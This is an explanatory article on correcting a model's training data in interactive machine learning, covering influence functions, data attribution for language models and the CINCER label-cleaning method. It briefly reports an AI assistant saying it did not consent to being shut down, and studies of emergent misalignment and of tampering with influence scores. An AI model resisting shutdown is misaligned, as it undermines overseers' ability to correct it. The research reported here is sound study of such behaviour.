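# Correcting a Model's Training Data Instead of Its Outputs: Human Feedback Loops in Interactive Machine Learning

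## Where a person can correct a learning system

In interactive machine learning, a person repeatedly inspects a model, gives feedback and sees the updated model. The feedback usually concerns the model's output. For example, the person supplies the right label for a picture or picks the better of two chatbot answers. But a model's behaviour comes largely from its training examples, and some systems let a person look at the examples behind a mistake and fix them. This is called data correction, and it can mean relabelling, deleting, reweighting, rewriting or adding examples before retraining the model.

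A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as photographs into "wolf" and "husky". Its developers start with a training set, in this case a collection of photographs, each with a label giving the answer they want. The model's parameters are numbers that determine how it gets from pixels to an answer. Training adjusts these numbers until the answers fit the labels, and the loss measures how badly they fit. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. This loss is close to 0 when the probability is 99 per cent and about 4.6 when it is 1 per cent.

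In the notation of Wu, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0*, the loss over a training set of n examples is an average:

L(θ) = (1/n) · [ ℓ(z₁, θ) + ℓ(z₂, θ) + … + ℓ(zₙ, θ) ]

Here θ stands for all the parameters, each z is one photograph with its label, and ℓ is the loss on that example. Training searches for the θ that makes L as small as possible, and retraining means running the search again after something has changed. Each photograph contributes one term to L, so deleting a photograph removes its term, relabelling it changes the term, and counting it twice has the same effect as adding an exact copy to the training set.

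### Three ways to correct one mistake

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier that could mistake a husky for a wolf. They picked twenty training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On sixty other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

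A person who sees the mistake can say that the animal is a husky, which is output correction. Whether this affects more than the one photograph depends on the system. In *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, a review of tools for outlining objects in images, Sporring (2026) points out that the same mark from a user may repair the current result, train the model for later images, or do both.

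If the software also highlights the parts of the photograph that most influenced its answer, and the snow is among them, the person can mark the snow as irrelevant. This is explanation correction. The snow is a confounder, a feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but isn't a reason for it. Highlighting helps people notice confounders. Ribeiro and his co-authors showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's answers, eight of them right, and then the same ten with explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from asking the same people the same questions twice.

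A person can correct a learning system by fixing its training data. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022), an overview of the field, gives a second version of the husky example, in which the classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf because one of the training photographs has the wrong label. The software finds that photograph and shows it to the person, who fixes the label.

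The two versions have different causes. In the 2016 experiment, the problem was the selection of the twenty photographs. Every label was right, so a person checking the labels would have found nothing to fix. Data correction could still help there, by adding photographs of huskies in snow and wolves on grass.

### Why a label carries so little

One of the founding systems of interactive machine learning relied entirely on people correcting its outputs. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, Fails and Olsen (2003) presented Crayons, a tool for designers who wanted a camera to pick out something such as a hand. The designer painted a few pixels as skin and a few as background. The program trained a classifier on them and showed how it classified the whole image, and the designer then painted over the areas it had misclassified. Fails and Olsen reported that training sets stayed at around 100,000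 pixels, when they could have passed a million, because designers painted only what needed correcting.

*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) credits Fails and Olsen with introducing the term "interactive machine learning" to human-computer interaction. Ware and colleagues had already used it in the title of a 2001 paper, *Interactive machine learning: letting users build classifiers*, in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*. Amershi and colleagues distinguish the approach by the size and speed of its steps. In the ordinary workflow, specialists collected data, chose features and tuned the model over long cycles, and the people who knew the subject commented on the results in between. In an interactive system, each update is immediate, affects one aspect of the model and changes it only slightly.

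The speed of each update matters, but so does how well the algorithm generalises from what the user has painted. Ten people tried Crayons with two training algorithms. In the figures Sporring cites, they needed on average three to four minutes with one and more than ten with the other to reach 97.5 per cent agreement with a reference. The algorithm with the shorter sessions took longer over each update but generalised better.

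Users of Crayons could see where the classifier failed but not why, and they could correct it only with labels, which give the right answer without the reason for it. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) demonstrates this problem with a small dataset of 5-by-5-pixel images in four colours. In every image of the first class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours; in the second class, neither was true. Either rule alone is enough for a perfect score, so the labels cannot distinguish a network that uses the corners from one that uses the top row. The network learned the corner rule every time the researchers restarted training, and more labels of the same kind would not have changed this. When they penalised the network for relying on the corners, it switched to the other rule. Annotations on fifty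 images were enough to achieve this, provided that every training step included some of them.

Labelling our photograph "husky" provides some evidence against the rule that snow means "wolf", because the photograph shows a husky in snow. But the label counts equally against any other rule that could have led to "wolf", such as one about the pose or the colour of the coat. A large model can also fit the new example by memorising it.

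People who give feedback seem to feel this limit. In active learning, a standard method in which the model picks examples and a person labels them, the questions can tire people. Amershi and colleagues describe a study in which participants who taught a robot this way reported losing track of what they were teaching. In another study they review, researchers showed people a printed explanation of a classifier's reasons for sorting emails and let them respond however they liked. The roughly 500 comments included proposals for new features and for different weights on existing ones.

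### The data-correction loop

Data correction takes more machinery than a paintbrush, since nobody can tell from a wrong answer which of several thousand training photographs produced it. The loop runs like this:

1. A person notices a fault. The classifier has called a husky a wolf.
2. Software looks for the training examples behind the fault, often with an influence function, a formula that estimates how the model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less.
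3. The software shows the most suspicious examples to a person.
4. The person corrects them or decides that they are fine. One of the huskies has the label "wolf", so the person relabels it.
5. The developers retrain the model on the changed training set.
6. They check whether the husky now comes out as a husky, and whether the other photographs still come out right.

In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a survey of work on language-processing models, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) warn that repairs to individual predictions can together make a model worse overall.

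Rain is an early system with most of this loop. Wu and colleagues built it for databases that run a classifier inside their queries. In one of their examples, a marketing firm's customers watch a chart of how many users are likely to leave. The firm gets its training data by scraping its customers' shopping sites. When a site renames a product category, the scraped records become incorrect, the retrained model underestimates how many users will leave, and a customer sees the count drop. The customer can complain that a point on the chart should be higher without labeling any individual prediction. Rain then searches for the smallest set of training records whose deletion would resolve the complaint.

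Trying every possible set is impractical because n records have 2ⁿ subsets. Even the twenty photographs of wolves and huskies would require about a million retrainings. With influence functions, the number of retrainings grows only in proportion to the number of records. Rain only deletes examples, though Wu and colleagues note that one could also modify or add them.

Developers of large language models now take similar steps during a single long training run. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a run in which software agents spot odd outputs and trace them to a data source, while people decide what to investigate first and approve the fixes.

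### What the person corrects and how the correction enters

What a person corrects is different from how the correction reaches the model. The formula for the loss shows the possible routes. Someone can change the examples z, add a new term to L, or set the parameters θ by hand. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni sort the studies in their survey in much the same way. Editing parameters is fast because it needs no retraining, but a person has to be able to understand the parameters, which rules out most modern models. Changing the data works with any model, however complex. Interventions in the training process, such as an extra loss term, sometimes work with only one kind of model.

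The penalty that Ross and colleagues used on the corner pixels is a good example of an added term. Their method goes by the initials RRR, and apart from a standard term that keeps the parameters small, its loss is

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ (A · g)²

The sum runs over every pixel of every training image. The gradient g measures how much the model's log-probabilities, added up over the classes, would change if that pixel changed slightly. A is 1 for pixels a person has marked as irrelevant and 0 for all others, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. When a person marks the snow in an image, training penalizes the model for being sensitive to those pixels.

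Teso and colleagues classify about twenty methods by the kind of feedback they take and, separately, by how they incorporate it. Six of them are enough to show the pattern.

| Method | What the person corrects | How the correction enters |
|---|---|---|
| CAIPI | Highlighted parts of an input | Added training examples |
| RRR | Highlighted parts of an input | Added loss term |
| FIND | Features that a text classifier has learned | Fixed constraint on the model |
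| EluciDebug | Weights of words in an email sorter | Edited parameters |
| HILDIF | Influence of training examples | Added training examples |
| CINCER | Labels of new and old examples | Relabelled training examples |

CAIPI and RRR can both start with a person marking the snow in a photograph as irrelevant. CAIPI, a method from Teso and Kersting's *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), then adds copies of the photograph to the training set, with the snow scrambled and the label unchanged. RRR does not change the training set. FIND, which Teso and colleagues group under the same type of feedback, blocks the features that the person rejects.

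CAIPI and HILDIF both add new training examples, but people give feedback on different things in each. People using HILDIF see the training texts that most influenced an answer and judge whether that influence is justified. HILDIF then adds reworded copies of the texts they judge relevant. A CAIPI user judges the reasons for one prediction and doesn't need to look at the training examples behind it, so a changed training set doesn't prove that anyone corrected the training data.

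The type of correction somewhat narrows the choice of path. Fixing a wrong label in the training set already changes the data, so there is little reason to translate the fix into a loss term. Corrections to a model's explanations can take either path, and the choice affects the result. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) applied one kind of feedback through both paths. They trained networks to sort 1,830 photographs of people into male and female, a task in which models tend to rely on the background. They used existing outlines of the people to simulate a user marking everything outside the outline as irrelevant.

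Without feedback, the classifier was right on 74.6 per cent of the test photographs, and the overlap between the highlighted area and the person's outline scored 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match. Scrambled copies, as in CAIPI, raised the overlap to 0.50 at best, but accuracy in that run fell to 66.1 per cent. The loss term never raised the overlap above 0.36, and it lowered accuracy by two to six points. One combination of the two methods reached an overlap of 0.46 with 74.9 per cent accuracy. The test set held only 257 photographs, so one point of accuracy is two or three photographs, and small differences in accuracy are not meaningful. The difference in overlap between the two methods is harder to attribute to chance.

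Changing the training data has been the most common approach, at least for language. Of the fifteen studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tabulate, eleven did so in at least one of their set-ups. But only four of the eleven used feedback that consisted purely of judgements about examples or their labels, and three of those four simulated the person giving it.

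## Tracing a prediction back to the training examples behind it

The developers can test whether one training photograph made the classifier call a husky a wolf by removing that photograph from the training set, retraining, and classifying the husky again. Leave-one-out retraining repeats this for every photograph and scores each one by how much the model's behaviour changes when it is missing. Training data attribution covers any method that estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, and most such methods are designed to produce similar scores with less computation.

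Leave-one-out retraining needs one training run per example. This is practical for twenty photographs, but MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, would require tens of thousands of runs. For a language model, even one run is expensive. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of pretraining in the millions of dollars. Leave-one-out retraining can also miss the influence of duplicated examples. If the training set contains the mislabelled husky twice, removing either copy may change very little because the other is still there.

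### From retraining to a formula

Influence functions estimate how a training example affects a prediction without retraining the model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, mostly for small datasets and linear models. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss L(θ). Instead of removing an example z outright, put a little extra weight ε on it, so that training minimises

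L(θ) + ε · ℓ(z, θ)

Every example already has weight 1/n in L. Setting ε to 1/n therefore adds a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/n removes z. Write θ(ε) for the parameters that minimise the new sum. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε · ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list with one slope for each parameter. Since the left-hand side is zero whatever the value of ε, its derivative with respect to ε is zero as well. Taking that derivative at ε = 0 gives

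H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) = 0

H is the Hessian, a square table of the second derivatives of L with one row and one column per parameter. It records how sharply the average loss curves. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

A person debugging a classifier cares about some behaviour f(θ), such as the loss on the misclassified husky, and not about the parameters themselves. By the chain rule,

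influence of z on f = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) points in the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. Training on z pushes the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ determines how far this push moves them in each direction. They move far in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, because doing so barely raises the loss on the other examples, and very little where the average loss curves steeply. Multiplying by ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ converts this movement into a change in the behaviour in question. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the whole product is a single number.

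If f is the loss on the husky and the influence of z is positive, giving z more weight makes the classifier do worse on the husky. A training photograph of a similar husky mislabeled "wolf" should have a large positive influence. Multiplying the influence by −1/n estimates how removing z would change f. Some researchers let f be the log-probability of the model's answer instead of the loss, and then a positive influence means that z supports the answer.

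All this assumes that L has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Both assumptions hold for models such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability, but neither holds for most neural networks.

### A worked example with four numbers

Computing a mean is a very small case of training a model. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is θ̂ = 4, which is the value of θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − z)² over the four numbers. The loss on the number 10 has the gradient θ̂ − z = 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1. This example measures influence on the mean itself, so f(θ) = θ and ∇f = 1. The influence of the 10 is −1 · 1 · (−6) = 6.

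Removing the 10 corresponds to ε = −¼. The formula predicts that the mean will change by −¼ · 6 = −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. The true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of all four examples. Removing the 10 takes away its pull on the mean, and it also takes away a quarter of the curvature, leaving only ¾ to resist the change. Dividing 1.5 by ¾ gives 2, which is exactly how far the mean really falls. In general, the minimum for a given ε is

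θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε) / (1 + ε)

This is a curve, and the influence function follows its tangent at ε = 0. Koh and Liang deliberately omit the curvature term because it hardly matters when one example is a tiny part of the training set. For a mean of n numbers, the estimate captures (n − 1)/n of the true change, which is three quarters here and 99.9 per cent with a thousand numbers.

### Finding wrong labels and missing patients

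With the formula, much of the work needs doing only once. The software computes H⁻¹∇f for the husky, then multiplies the result by the gradient of each training example in turn. Koh and Liang compared such estimates with real retraining. For logistic regression on the handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, which had not finished converging, the correlation was 0.86 across the 100 most influential images. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is none.)

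In one of their case studies, every label was right and the fault lay in which patients the data included, much as with the wolves in snow. The researchers trained logistic regression to predict which of about 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. They could not find the fault from the model's weights, because 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. They then picked one misjudged child at random and computed each training patient's influence on that prediction. The four remaining children scored 30 to 40 times higher than the next patient on the list. Someone who saw that list would have a good idea of which patients to add.

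Their repair experiment used the Enron spam dataset, with 4,147 emails for training and 1,035 for testing. They flipped the labels of a random 10 per cent of the training emails, then checked the training emails in one of three orders: by influence, by loss, or at random. Checking by influence required the fewest inspections to repair the dataset, and the result held across 40 repetitions with different flipped labels.

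The inspector was a simulation that corrected every flipped label it checked, so the experiment tested the order of inspection, not whether a person could recognise a wrong label. Random flips are also an easier test than real mistakes, which probably occur more often in emails that are hard to judge.

In this experiment, Koh and Liang scored each training email by its influence on its own loss rather than on the loss of a misclassified test email. This self-influence score estimates how much worse the model would do on an email if it had never trained on it. Sorting by ordinary loss can miss a mislabelled email that the model has fit, perhaps because the email contains rare words whose weights can change without harming predictions on other emails. Self-influence is better at catching these cases. It needs no test set or user complaint, but it shows only the suspicious email, while a system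 such as CINCER also shows the examples that make it suspicious.

### Scaling up to language models

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the largest that Grosse and colleagues studied, the Hessian H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by approximating H⁻¹∇f in many small steps. But each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, an accurate answer can take thousands of steps, and the whole procedure must be repeated for each new behaviour.

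Grosse and his co-authors, at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, used an approximation called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). It first replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a closely related matrix that never has negative curvature. It then treats each layer of the network as independent of the others, which splits this huge matrix into one block per layer.

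Each block is still far too big. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates the block by combining two tables of a million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC uses these tables to find a set of directions in which the layer's weights can move, then measures the curvature along each direction separately, which is called the "eigenvalue correction". Inverting the block then only requires dividing by these curvatures, after adding a small constant called damping to avoid dividing by values close to zero.

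In tests by Grosse and his colleagues, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the step-by-step procedure and, when there were several behaviours to trace, orders of magnitude faster. They applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of such a model's parameters, and left out the attention layers.

Computing gradients for the whole training corpus would take as much computation as pretraining the model again, and the straightforward method repeats this for every behaviour. The researchers reduced the work in two ways. In the first, they computed gradients only for the 10,000 texts with the most word overlap with the prompt and answer. This takes little computation but misses cases where a model has generalised from a text with different words. In the second, they compressed the gradients of many behaviours until they fitted in memory together, then computed the gradient of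 each training text once and compared it with all of them. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the corpus, though this was at least 10 million passages in most experiments.

Gradient projection shrinks the training gradients instead. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) explains that TRAK multiplies each gradient, a list with one number per model parameter, by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list. This roughly preserves how closely any two gradients align, and the shorter lists can be stored for later use.

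The most influential texts changed with the size of the model. In one test, an AI assistant had said that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts only shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Both were pretrained models rather than the assistant itself, so the results suggest where such an answer could have come from in pretraining but don't explain why the finished assistant gave it.

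A language model's answers tend to draw on a great many texts, which makes them harder to correct through the data than a classifier's mistake caused by a single mislabelled photograph. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the most influential 1 per cent of texts accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the behaviour. In the eight cases that Grosse and his co-authors plotted for the largest model, no single text was estimated to multiply the probability of the answer by more than about 2.7.

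### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

Someone who wants to know why a chatbot flatters its users has to choose one flattering answer for f. The most influential texts may then match the answer's topic or wording and have nothing to do with flattery. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by changing f and keeping most of the formula the same.

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these activations that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery or malice. Call the direction v and the activations a(x, θ). Concept Influence sets

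f(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

so the score estimates how much a training example strengthens the trait, where the ordinary method would estimate its effect on the words of one answer. The method still needs a test prompt x, as well as someone who has thought of the trait beforehand and found a direction for it.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, behaves badly in general. They built four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half bad, and ranked the examples by their estimated effect on an "evil" trait. To check the rankings, they retrained the model without the top examples, or with only those, and had another language model score the results. Concept Influence gave better rankings than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

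This method is no faster than the ordinary one. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, against 1,161 for the ordinary method, and neither figure includes the time spent approximating the inverse Hessian. A simpler score, the vector filter, leaves out the Hessian and the gradients and only measures how strongly a training example activates the direction v. It took 57 seconds. The filter did well when the bad data resembled the test questions, but on a dataset of wrong solutions to maths problems it sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples.

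The vector filter, which takes little compute, did better on real data, though. Fine-tuning a base model on OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 per cent of the data that the filter ranked safest also raised the instruction score to 67, but raised the evil score only to 0.8. The safety gain is small in absolute terms because the model's evil score was low to begin with.

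### How well the estimates match retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining on networks of increasing size. They began with a network so small that they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between the estimates and retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a common penalty that keeps parameters small, but only 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

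On the handwritten digits, a small network reached a correlation of 0.95 for the test image with the highest loss, while ResNet-50, a much deeper network, reached 0.24. The results also depended on which test image the researchers chose and which training images they looked at. In the small network, estimates were good for the most influential training images and much worse for those ranked lower. The poor estimates for lower-ranked images matter less for data correction, where a person sees only the top of the list.

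On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. But training the original model a little longer on all the data lowered the loss on one test image by 0.68. A change that large makes the effect of removing one photograph hard to detect, so the low correlations reflect noise in the retraining as well as errors in the estimates.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates accurately approximate something other than the result of retraining. They split the gap between estimate and retraining into five parts. Two are calculation errors, which come from following a tangent instead of the curve, as with the four numbers, and from inverting the Hessian only approximately. Both were small in neural networks. The other three come from what the formula leaves out. The formula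 starts from the trained network, while retraining starts from scratch. The damping keeps the parameters close to where they were. Real training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.

The question that the formula does answer, according to Bae and his co-authors, is what they call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It gives the parameters that minimise

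average of D(new output, old output) + ε · ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ̂‖²

θ̂ is the parameters at the end of training, whether or not they are at a minimum. The divergence D measures how far the network's output on each training example has moved from its output at θ̂, and λ is the damping. With a negative ε, the network unlearns z while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible.

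For networks trained on the handwritten digits, they deleted random training examples one at a time and compared the estimated change in test loss with three reference measures. The table gives the correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the trained network | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
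| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each figure is based on only about 20 deletions, which is too few to usefully compare the networks in the first two columns. But the difference from the last column is too large to be due to chance.

The PBRF has since become a standard reference. Grosse and colleagues used it to check EK-FAC, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it to judge estimates for whole groups of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a way to drop the formula's unrealistic assumptions.

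A high influence score is a good reason to look at a training example, but a poor forecast of what deleting it will do. Bae and his co-authors argue that finding mislabelled examples doesn't require predicting the exact result of retraining, and the Enron experiment supports them. But if a developer deletes an example and retrains from scratch, the result may differ from the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which is what the scores approximate. Grosse and his co-authors acknowledge that they did not test how well the PBRF captures what happens in real training.

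### Results on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples, then checked whether influence scores could identify the harmful examples behind a harmful answer. When half of the examples were harmful, the top-ranked example for Llama 2 was harmful at least 92 per cent of the time. With 20 harmful examples among 230 harmless ones, this fell to between 0.1 and 7.3 per cent, depending on the method. A much simpler technique, which ranks training examples by how similar their activations are to those of the answer, still reached 97.7 per cent.

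Influence functions may fail on large models for several reasons. Damping can outweigh the curvature, so the inverse Hessian has almost no effect and the score reduces to a comparison of two gradients. It is also hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The most basic objection is that changes in parameters may not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and by about 91 with the harmful data.

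This last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The influence formula multiplies the movement of the parameters by ∇f, so it counts only movement that affects the behaviour in question, and two movements of equal length can get very different scores. Li and his co-authors also did not test EK-FAC, which clearly outperformed a plain comparison of gradients in experiments by Grosse and his co-authors. Still, according to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several other studies have found that influence estimates in language models correspond only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

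Methods for tracing predictions are hard to test, partly because nobody knows for certain which texts taught a language model a given fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, solved this by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented functions and sorting rules, which it could have learned only from their documents. For the functions, when a single document taught each fact, the EK-FAC method found the right document 70 per cent of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, it found 45 per cent of them. With the same change, another method, TRAK, fell from about 90 per cent to below 10. It fell to almost nothing when the researchers added irrelevant documents worded like the test questions.

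Similarity of activations, which had worked well for Li and his co-authors, did consistently badly here. A difference between the tasks may explain this. Telling harmful requests from recipes and recycling tips takes only a rough sense of the topic, while the invented facts were all of the same kind and differed in details. Plain keyword search did well because each invented fact had its own distinctive words.

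Yu and his co-authors traced much of the failure to the loss. With the usual loss, −log p, the gradient for each word contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. Once the model has learned a fact well enough to predict the key word with 99 per cent confidence, this factor shrinks the word's gradient to a hundredth of what it would otherwise be, and the gradients from the filler words around it outweigh it. The researchers replaced the loss with −log[p/(1 − p)], which removes the factor, and scored each document by its strongest words alone. On the hardest version of the function task, the share of correct documents found by a plain comparison of gradients rose from 1 per cent to 100. Across methods and datasets, the gains ranged from 35 to 72 percentage points. The change of loss also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts, where the researchers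 checked the rankings by retraining.

Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2026) showed in *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* that an attacker can also shift influence scores in a chosen direction by making small changes to the model.

Some newer estimators don't use the Hessian of the finished model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes one that trains one copy of the model towards an answer and another away from it, then ranks the training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies. Another method, MAGIC, fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, then differentiates through every training step. According to *MathaMAGICal* (2026), this computes the influence function exactly for that one run, without assuming that training reached a minimum. The result is still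 a linear approximation, as with the four numbers. How well it predicts retraining depends on the training recipe, because some settings make the outcome respond less smoothly to a change in the data. Tracing many predictions this way also takes a lot of computation, so *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes estimating all their scores together from a limited number of such calculations.

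## Relabelling doubtful examples together with the examples that cast the doubt

Wrong labels, or label noise, are common in training data. A person can often correct one in a few seconds, but it is hard to know which labels to check. Koh and Liang searched for wrong labels in a finished dataset. In many applications, however, people keep adding labels while the model is in use, so the software can ask them about a doubtful label soon after they give it.

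Zeni and colleagues introduced skeptical learning in 2019 for phone assistants that learn from their owners' reports. Suppose an app asks a student every half hour where she is. She taps "home", but her phone's sensor readings look like those she has previously labelled "university". If the model gives "university" a much higher probability than "home", the app asks her to check her answer. It then stores whatever she says and does not ask again.

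The original version used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees and can be very confident about examples unlike any it has trained on. *Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2020) replaced the forest with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. The software challenges the user with probability Φ(m/σ), where m is the model's score for its own label minus its score for the user's label, σ is the uncertainty, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of a challenge is 69 per cent when m is half of σ and 98 per cent when m is twice σ. On simulated data, the new version always predicted better than one that never challenged the user, but it asked 10 to 20 more questions.

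But the model predicts a different label because of earlier examples, and some of those may be wrong. In the first days the software accepts every answer because it has too little data to challenge any. If the student carelessly labels several mornings at the university "home", the model learns to predict "home" there. It will then challenge her when she correctly answers "university" and accept "home" when she gets it wrong. Skeptical learning rechecks only the new label, so the early mistakes stay in the training set.

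### How CINCER finds a counter-example

Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, let the person correct the old examples as well. Their algorithm, CINCER, works as follows:

1. A new example x arrives with the label ỹ. The software finds the label ŷ that the model considers most probable and computes the margin, P(ŷ | x) − P(ỹ | x).
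2. If the margin is below a threshold τ, the example joins the training set unchanged.
3. Otherwise, the software searches the training set for a counter-example, an old example that supports the model's preference for ŷ.
4. The annotator sees both examples with their labels and can relabel either, both or neither.
5. The software stores both examples with the annotator's labels and retrains the model.

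Teso and colleagues wanted the counter-example to explain the suspicion, so removing it and retraining should make the new label more probable. They call such an example contrastive. If θ₋ₖ stands for the parameters after retraining without the old example zₖ, the most contrastive example is the one that maximises

P(ỹ | x; θ₋ₖ) − P(ỹ | x; θ)

Computing this directly would take one retraining per old example before every question, so CINCER estimates it with influence functions. The counter-example should also be influential, meaning that correcting it, if it is wrong, should improve the model as much as possible. Both conditions lead to the same score. The loss on the new example is ℓ = −log P(ỹ | x), so the gradient of the probability is −P(ỹ | x) times the gradient of the loss. The factor P(ỹ | x) is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the ranking. CINCER therefore picks the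 zₖ with the largest

score = −∇ℓ(new example)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zₖ)

This measures influence on one new example, which is narrower than an improvement to the whole model.

Finally, the annotator must be able to see why the old example counts against the new label. CINCER therefore searches only among old examples labelled ŷ. If the old label is right, the new one is probably wrong, and if the new one is right, the old one should be checked again. An outlier can still score highly without resembling the new example, so Teso and colleagues suggest the search could also be limited to similar-looking examples.

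### Why CINCER uses the Fisher matrix

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, but the networks in CINCER stop training early and rarely reach one. The Hessian may then have negative curvature in some directions, which reverses the sign of their contributions to the score, or curvature close to zero, which makes their contributions enormous. Teso and colleagues tried several standard remedies, including weight decay, without satisfactory results.

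They replaced H with the Fisher information matrix:

F = (1/n) Σₖ Σᵧ P(y | xₖ) · g gᵀ, where g = ∇ log P(y | xₖ)

The inner sum runs over every possible label y for the old example xₖ, not just the one in the training set, and weights each by the probability the model gives it. Along any direction v, the curvature in F is an average of (v · g)², so it can't be negative.

For these classifiers, F equals the Gauss–Newton Hessian that Grosse and colleagues used on language models. The full Hessian has another term, which grows with the gap between the model's predictions and the training labels. When the labels are clean and the model fits them well, this term is small and the two matrices are nearly equal. A wrong label that the model hasn't memorised leaves a large gap, so the full Hessian is less reliable on the noisy data that CINCER is meant to clean. To save time, Teso and colleagues computed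 F only for the last layer of the network, a version they call Top Fisher.

### One round with two handwritten digits

Suppose a classifier has trained on 100 images of fours and nines. (All the numbers are invented.) A new image arrives with the label "4". Its top is closed, as in a nine, and the model gives "9" a probability of 0.80 and "4" a probability of 0.20. The margin of 0.60 is above a threshold of 0.2, so CINCER searches the old images labelled "9".

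With two classes and only the last layer, the score is a product of three numbers. The first is the gap between the new label and the model's prediction, 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. The second is the same gap for the old image. The third is the similarity between the two images' inputs to the last layer, weighted by F⁻¹.

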